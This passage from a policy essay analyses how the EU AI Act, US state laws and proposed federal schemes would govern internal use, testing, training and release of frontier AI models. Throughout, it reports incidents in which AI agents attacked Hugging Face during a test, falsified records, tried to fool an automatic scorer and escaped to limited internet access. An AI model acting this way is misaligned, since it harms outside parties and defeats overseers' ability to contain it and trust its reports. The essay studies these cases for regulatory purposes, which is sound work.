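Another sentence in the preamble supports the opposite view, lifting the duties for models used in purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. The Commission's guidance likewise counts internal use as placing a model on the market only if the use is essential in that sense or affects people's rights in the EU. An agent that books meeting rooms is clearly not essential. But Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic would struggle to argue that its products didn't depend on that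 work. A model used only to explore ideas for a distant successor would be harder to classify.

A developer could also claim the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because the developer must have built the model solely for science, and general-purpose models have many purposes. The Act does not define scientific research, but its preamble distinguishes it from research aimed at products. To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Under that law, research to develop a product or improve its manufacture can take place in a full-scale factory. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific research, while using a frontier model to make more efficient use of the company's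 chips would be product research, which the Act covers.

Pistillo concedes that size is a doubtful guide to whether work is scientific research. CERN's particle collider is enormous, yet nobody doubts that it is for science. The term "scientific research" is also broad in European data protection law and includes privately funded and applied work. In AI, a general finding about how models learn can soon go into a commercial product, so the purpose of an experiment may change after it ends.

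Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, agrees with Pistillo that the Act may apply to models that never reach the public. The question is still open, because the Commission's guidance is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it. The Act would also be harder to apply to a company that kept its best model in California and let only its American staff use it. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe used the model's output, but that connection to Europe would be much less direct than a sale there.

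If a model isn't for sale, the Act covers it only once the developer starts using it, even on Pistillo's reading. Article 2(8) would still exempt at least some of the training and testing before then. OpenAI's agents set up their first message board during training and attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a company's European staff were already using the same model for other work, the exemption might no longer apply, so the company's duties could depend on when those staff first used the model. The Act also treats equally dangerous projects differently, because a developer that intends to sell a model has duties from the start of pretraining, while one that intends to keep it may have none for months.

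Reporting duties under the Act are somewhat broader. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports of later incidents. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### Three state laws on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their own models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The state can penalise a company that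 breaks its own framework, but it doesn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small penalty for a company that could be fined €600 million in Europe.

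*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the Californian and New York laws with the EU's. Both states require developers to send them summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which the EU does not. But the states don't receive the test results behind these confidential summaries, and nobody independent checks the summaries. Some duties apply only when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the laws don't define the word, so developers can largely decide for themselves when those duties begin. New York's law makes developers register, so the state knows which companies to watch but not what models they are running. California's law protects employees who report dangers, but New York's does not.

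A quarterly summary may also be out of date when it arrives. Customer products have to stay fairly stable, but a developer can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time. Kwon and Casper contrast quarterly reporting with the regulation of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

Supporters of SB 53 think its light touch suits a field in which companies have most of the expertise and evidence is still limited. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later rules. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims, though so far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen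 the checking, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

Illinois goes further on verification. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Letting auditors enter a company and examine how it uses its models would address one of Kwon and Casper's main objections, but annual audits would still be slow for a technology in which agents can go from their first message board to an attack on another company in two months.

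### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside this definition. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the result would have been the same under the other two.

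Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm, at minimum bodily injury. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights qualifies only if someone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

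OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion for tests probably didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the deception condition was met, because when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the attack did limited damage, far short of 50 deaths.

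Later evidence shows that some agents falsified records and tried to fool the automatic scorer, which strengthens the case for a duty to report. But SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so the period would have ended around 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. The law therefore requires a company to judge how alarming an incident is before anyone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that a duty to report shouldn't depend on information that the reports are supposed to produce.

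When the duty does apply, a company has to provide little more than the date and a short description. OpenAI volunteered far more in this case. A less forthcoming company could have told the state nothing, and Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt, much as airlines must report serious incidents as well as crashes. They also want states to be free to pass the information on, because some of the laws restrict what a state may share about internal use, and federal agencies are better placed to act on national security threats.

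### An unplanned American trial of approval before release

The federal government has no comparable law. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation for more than a year, but changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of its hacking ability. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared a planned vetting process to the FDA's approval of drugs. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it evaluate their models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

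The executive order of 2 June was milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. It called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it imposed no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Claude Fable. Anthropic had decided to widen access to both. It decided it couldn't enforce the ban customer by customer, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after private talks with the White House. Fable returned with new safeguards that limit what it can do and more often pass requests to a weaker model. OpenAI, meanwhile, initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

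The public learned little about the government's reasons for the controls on Fable, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Another company had claimed that users could get around Fable's safeguards, but the public heard of this only through the press. Anthropic reported that officials had tested the model earlier and assured the company that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, without a published expert assessment. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it, and they were still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

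These events are the closest thing to a trial of approval before release for frontier AI, but they provide little evidence about whether approval makes anyone safer, because there were only two cases and nothing to compare them with. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable's safeguards had a dangerous hole. If they did, closing it was probably worth less than three weeks without the model. If not, businesses around the world lost a product they relied on, with no gain in safety. The episode does show that an American government can stop a release within days without any new law, and that companies can have good reason to fear the consequences of staying out of an officially voluntary scheme.

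### What a drug company would have been owed

A drug company whose product the FDA refuses has legal protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The drug statute lists the grounds for refusal, such as inadequate tests of safety or too little evidence that the drug works. These grounds are open to argument, but companies can tell roughly what they mean from decades of guidance and past decisions. AI developers had no published standard for a safe model, so they faced the kind of uncertainty that delayed the pioneers in Stern's study of medical devices.

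The FDA has deadlines for its decisions and must explain a refusal in writing, so the company knows what it would have to fix. The improvised process of 2026 was much faster than a drug review, but it had no limit on how long the controls could last, and a developer with less influence in Washington might have waited far longer.

The largest difference is in the right to appeal. A drug company can demand a hearing and then take the FDA to a federal appeals court. The main export control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A developer who sued would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims like those Daniel Bernstein made about his encryption program, but Anthropic negotiated instead.

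An emergency doesn't fully explain the lack of protections. Drug law lets the government suspend an approval immediately if a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, but it must promptly notify the company and offer it an expedited hearing. An AI law could likewise allow a fast decision followed soon by a review.

Cato concludes that the current American system is even worse than a formal licensing process. It considers the FDA open to political pressure and too slow a model for AI, but notes that an established agency must at least decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. It mainly fears that a government could use vague powers to punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic's case gave some reason for that fear. According to Jordamøn, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its safeguards for military use. No public evidence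 shows that the June controls were retaliation, but the government hasn't published its reasons, so it can't easily show otherwise.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts and describes the result as licensing in practice. Supporters of an agency can argue that if the government is going to block models anyway, Congress should name the body that decides, give it experts and tell it what evidence to require. Cato also wants Congress to pass a law, though one with clear limits that applies only to significant risks. Dean Ball warns that a licensing body would have too much power over AI. That remains a good reason to write a narrow statute, but it is less persuasive as a reason to have none, since the White House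 used much the same power in June without a statute.

A better release process would not have covered the internal-only model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face ten days after Fable returned. Export controls could in principle apply to a developer's internal work, because a ban on access by foreign nationals, taken literally, includes foreign employees. But an employee's nationality has little to do with whether an agent escapes.

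### Foreign models with public weights

American export controls, which can keep American models from foreigners, can't stop Americans from using a foreign model. Once a developer abroad publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it. The government could forbid federal agencies and their contractors to use the model, or press hosting companies to remove it, but copies would remain. An unapproved drug is easier to keep out because somebody has to manufacture every dose and carry it across a border.

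European law has somewhat more reach. The Act applies to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, and it excuses developers of free, open models from some paperwork unless the models pose systemic risk. A foreign developer with European customers has reason to comply, because it could lose access to them and pay a fine. A laboratory that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and the Commission can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

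This limits what a government can gain by holding back a domestic model. Suppose the best foreign model with public weights is six months behind the best American one. Delaying an American release by 30 days would give companies and hospitals 30 more days to repair the weaknesses such a model could exploit. A nine-month delay would give them only about six useful months, because after that attackers could get much the same ability from the foreign model. The last three months would mainly hurt the American developer and its customers. So a short delay is easier to justify than a long one, and it is worth most if defenders can use the model during it, as Microsoft and others did with Mythos.

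## Proposals to regulate AI development, and what the public supports

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the US government to regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with the power to keep unsafe ones off the market. By the end of November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use too. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives that attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors as his two reasons for slowing down. Other proposals also differ mainly in how early a company would need outside approval.

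### Permission to release

The June plan, which Amodei set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A government agency or a government-authorised private tester would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

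Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, and the veto it proposes is much weaker than an aviation regulator's. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

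The bill reverses the burden of proof used for aircraft. Boeing can't sell a new design until the FAA agrees that it is safe, but under the bill a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. When nobody can measure the risk well, neither side may be able to prove its case. An FAA-style rule would then keep the model off the market, while the bill would allow its release. Developers would also have less reason to test their models under the bill.

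The main objection to Amodei's agency concerns its power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules. Involving a judge would address the first complaint fairly well, particularly after the unexplained export controls of June. It would not stop large companies from writing the rules, and the draft bill did come from one of the companies it would regulate.

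Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes that a private body regulate frontier AI. He would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which polices them under a federal agency's supervision. TechCentral reports that the AI body would cover every frontier-class model, regardless of where it was made or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of tests before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Independent experts would hold most board seats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea almost immediately.

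Critics mostly object to the funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from two federal agencies, compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when firms paid the agencies that rated their securities. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining "safe". It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's best targets for spies.

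FINRA also has power over its members that the new body would lack, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. A developer could decline the new body's tests until Congress made them compulsory. OpenAI's own plan from June would have had a similar weakness. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the plan's evaluator could not block a release.

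Hassabis's tests, like other checks at release, would have missed the internal model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's bill mentions a model's "use", but the harm at Hugging Face was far below the bill's thresholds.

### Waiting before internal use

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". In December, the Future of Life Institute proposed the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent tests before anyone uses or deploys an advanced system and would ban the most dangerous systems.

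In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports something similar. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when training began and again when internal use began. If the model was much more capable than earlier ones, the developer could not use it to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Safety research would be exempt.

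Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a company takes 180 days to produce each generation of model, and each depends on the one before, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would triple it to 90. So the rule would slow development only a little while people still did much of the work, and would slow it most when AI was advancing fastest. In practice the effect would be weaker, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait.

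Anthropic is trying a much shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 84 days in all, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

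Outsiders also can't easily check that Anthropic is waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt as safety research. This is a serious weakness in a voluntary promise. A law could reduce it by requiring logs of which model did which work and letting an outside examiner read them.

A waiting period also has to allow tests, since the purpose of waiting is to get their results. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a waiting period would not have prevented it unless the developer had also been required to contain the model properly.

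Some people would go further and let a company use a model for AI research only after the public had used it for three to nine months. This would stop developers from keeping their best research tools secret, and METR found weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 reassuring. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that public use would reveal what a model might do with access to a developer's research tools and training systems. The rule would also give companies a reason to release models they would otherwise hold back. Under it, Anthropic would have had to release Mythos to the public in spring 2026 or not use it for research.

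### What a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants a regulator that would prohibit "autonomous self-improvement". Inspectors enforcing the ban would have to distinguish prohibited research from ordinary AI research, most of which already involves coding agents.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI speeding up the development of AI. A ban based on this definition would cover every frontier developer today, along with any university student who asks a chatbot to fix code for training a model. Amodei defines full recursive self-improvement much more narrowly, as an AI building its successor with no human involvement. A developer could avoid a ban based on that definition by having one employee approve each plan without reading it.

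A more workable rule would list the decisions that a person must make after a proper review, such as starting a large training run, choosing what the next model is rewarded for, or changing its monitors. The table shows how the three versions would apply to the same work.

| What the agent does | Ban on AI speeding up AI development | Ban on AI building its successor alone | Listed decisions need a person |
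|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes a bug in a training program | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Runs 1,000 small experiments and picks the best method | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed until a large run uses the method |
| Writes the problems that will train the next model | Forbidden | Allowed if a person asked for them | Allowed after a person reviews them |
| Starts a large training run after an employee clicks "yes" | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden unless the employee reviewed the plan |
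| Designs, trains and tests its successor alone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The list would have to be short, because Anthropic has more than 30,000 agents at work at a time. If each needed one decision a day and a proper review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 625 people. Review would probably become a formality long before the workload reached that level. A person can also review a plan honestly without understanding it, and this will happen more often as agents' work gets more advanced.

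Governments could also regulate the pace of research, whoever does it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. A law could require a review when that rate passed some limit. But METR needed internal data and staff interviews to make the estimate, and Khan notes that there are no accepted measures of self-improvement yet.

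The exemption for safety research creates another problem, because such research can also make AI more commercially useful. Researchers developed the method of training models on human preferences partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a new model could work on the next such method from its first day.

### Permission to train

Licences for development are an older idea. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards and a duty to register and report, so that the government could see what developers were doing. They also discussed requiring licences to release models, and possibly to develop them. Some of them worked for OpenAI or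 Google DeepMind, so the idea had supporters in the industry from the start.

ControlAI's proposal for Britain relies on computation thresholds, as does the training authorisation in *Certified Safe*. The proposed regulator would run a three-tier licensing system and check that models were safe before, during and after development.

Before training, a regulator could usefully inspect the training setup, though not the model itself. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers rules on training security the least controversial of the current proposals. In September an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network and got limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its defences. A licence could require isolated networks, constant monitoring and a tested way to stop the run, all of which an inspector can check on the first day.

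A government could also delay a training run, as Anthropic has done by postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

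A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only about three days because its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A calculation much simpler than a forecaster's shows how. Suppose the delayed model would have made the company's research 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. With a 50% speed-up, it would lose three weeks. If the delayed model were the first dangerous one, the company would have a dangerous model six weeks later than otherwise, though a competitor might build one first.

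A delay can also do more than postpone if developers use the time to improve security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Six weeks of repairs might prevent a theft that a six-week pause alone would not.

### Limits on capability

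On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor what a model did. OpenAI wants the leading companies to agree on common standards because pausing its own most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

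To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's average error. Small training runs help to predict L, so a developer could estimate before an expensive run whether the finished model would cross a limit on perplexity. Few tests of dangerous skills allow developers to estimate results before training.

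Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. Kaplan also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for success.

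This criticism is strong because post-training can make a model far better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer near the limit could stop pretraining early, use the saved computation for post-training, and might end up with a more dangerous model. Even when developers are honest, perplexity is hard to compare because it depends on how each model divides text. If two models find the same passage equally predictable overall, but one divides it into 100 fragments and the other into 200, a perplexity of 7.4 for the first is equivalent to 2.7 for the second. Measuring the error per character would solve that problem, but not the one about post-training.

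Any company could also leave an agreement with the others, and competitors who agree to limit what they make may break antitrust law. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will need government support for this reason. He proposes that a qualified agency set the thresholds and have the power to block the training or deployment of a model that passes one without a matching improvement in safety. His essay doesn't suggest values for the thresholds, though choosing them is the hardest part.

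Others want a ban instead of a series of limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would avoid the question of which safeguards are good enough, but somebody would still have to measure when a system had become too capable.

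### Examiners in the building

Banks and nuclear plants have resident examiners, officials who work on site and don't have to wait for a report. In his September essay, Amodei proposed the same for AI. Outside evaluators would have almost as much access as employees and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic gave METR researchers such access in October, and OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations in November.

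The companies still control some of the terms on which these evaluators work. Under its published terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI agrees on the scope of each assessment with the evaluator and can ask for publication to be delayed. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both companies but thinks the access they give has fallen short of what they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed in September, asks each company to work with an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee. But the accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

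*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November, instead proposes placing a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to the company's models and buildings, and would review safeguards while the company was still building the model. They would cover only national security, not business decisions or what a chatbot may talk about.

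Resident examiners could have seen the message board at OpenAI in May, but they might not have understood it any better than OpenAI's own staff did. Dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when it lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in London, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information from its regulator. Examiners who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its outlook, as may the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA. Rotating examiners between companies would help, though few people have the right skills.

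The framework would also sort models by hazard, using levels modeled on the biosafety levels in biology and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would define the levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test the levels against real incidents. More dangerous models would need stronger protection from the start of development.

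The nuclear method is hard to apply to AI because it relies on measured amounts of material. In simplified terms, officials divide the amount of each radioactive material in a building by a published threshold for that material and add up the results. If a building holds half the threshold amount of one material and 60% of another, the total is 1.1, which puts it in the category. An AI model has no such inventory. Assessments of its hazard depend on tests that it may recognise as tests, and the hazard may change if somebody connects it to new tools next month.

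The levels would be more useful for deciding on safeguards than for ranking models precisely. The research organisation RAND already has a five-level scale of this kind for security. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that both companies are at or just below level 3. A rule could forbid a company at level 3 from training a model whose theft would be a disaster. The agency would then need only a rough estimate of the model's hazard, because the company's security would fall far short of what the model needed.

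### What people say they want

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from NBC's exit poll. But the question combined AI with data centres, so people worried about electricity bills and people worried about escaped AI agents could both have said yes.

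In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or have AI develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%, and 9% chose faster development. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts.

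In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, more like the government's regulation of drugs than self-regulation by companies. The institute campaigns for such rules, and the word "superhuman" probably alarms people more than "advanced" would.

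British opinion looks much the same. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a 2025 survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

By late 2026, many Americans also thought AI was developing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow.

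With 2,000 people chosen at random, sampling error is only about two percentage points, too small to explain these majorities. The wording of the question can matter much more. Gallup's question mentioned a drawback only in abstract terms. Gallup did not ask people whether they would wait an extra year for a better cancer drug, or accept that a Chinese company might release a comparable model first. Support would probably fall if the question named drawbacks like these, though it would have to fall 30 points from 80% to lose a majority.

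The polls give a government reasonable grounds to think that most people would consent to slower development and to a regulator with the power to stop a product, but not that they would consent to any particular regulator. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure people use AI appropriately. People can want a rule but distrust the officials who would enforce it, which may be why independent testers did so well in Gallup's survey.

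The polls provide almost no evidence about how the public wants AI regulation to be designed. A person who supports safety tests may be picturing a check before sale, as with a drug, and may not know that a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. Public support for tests therefore can't settle whether they should come before release, internal use or training. It also can't show whether 60 days is long enough to find a hidden flaw, or whether perplexity is a good measure of danger.
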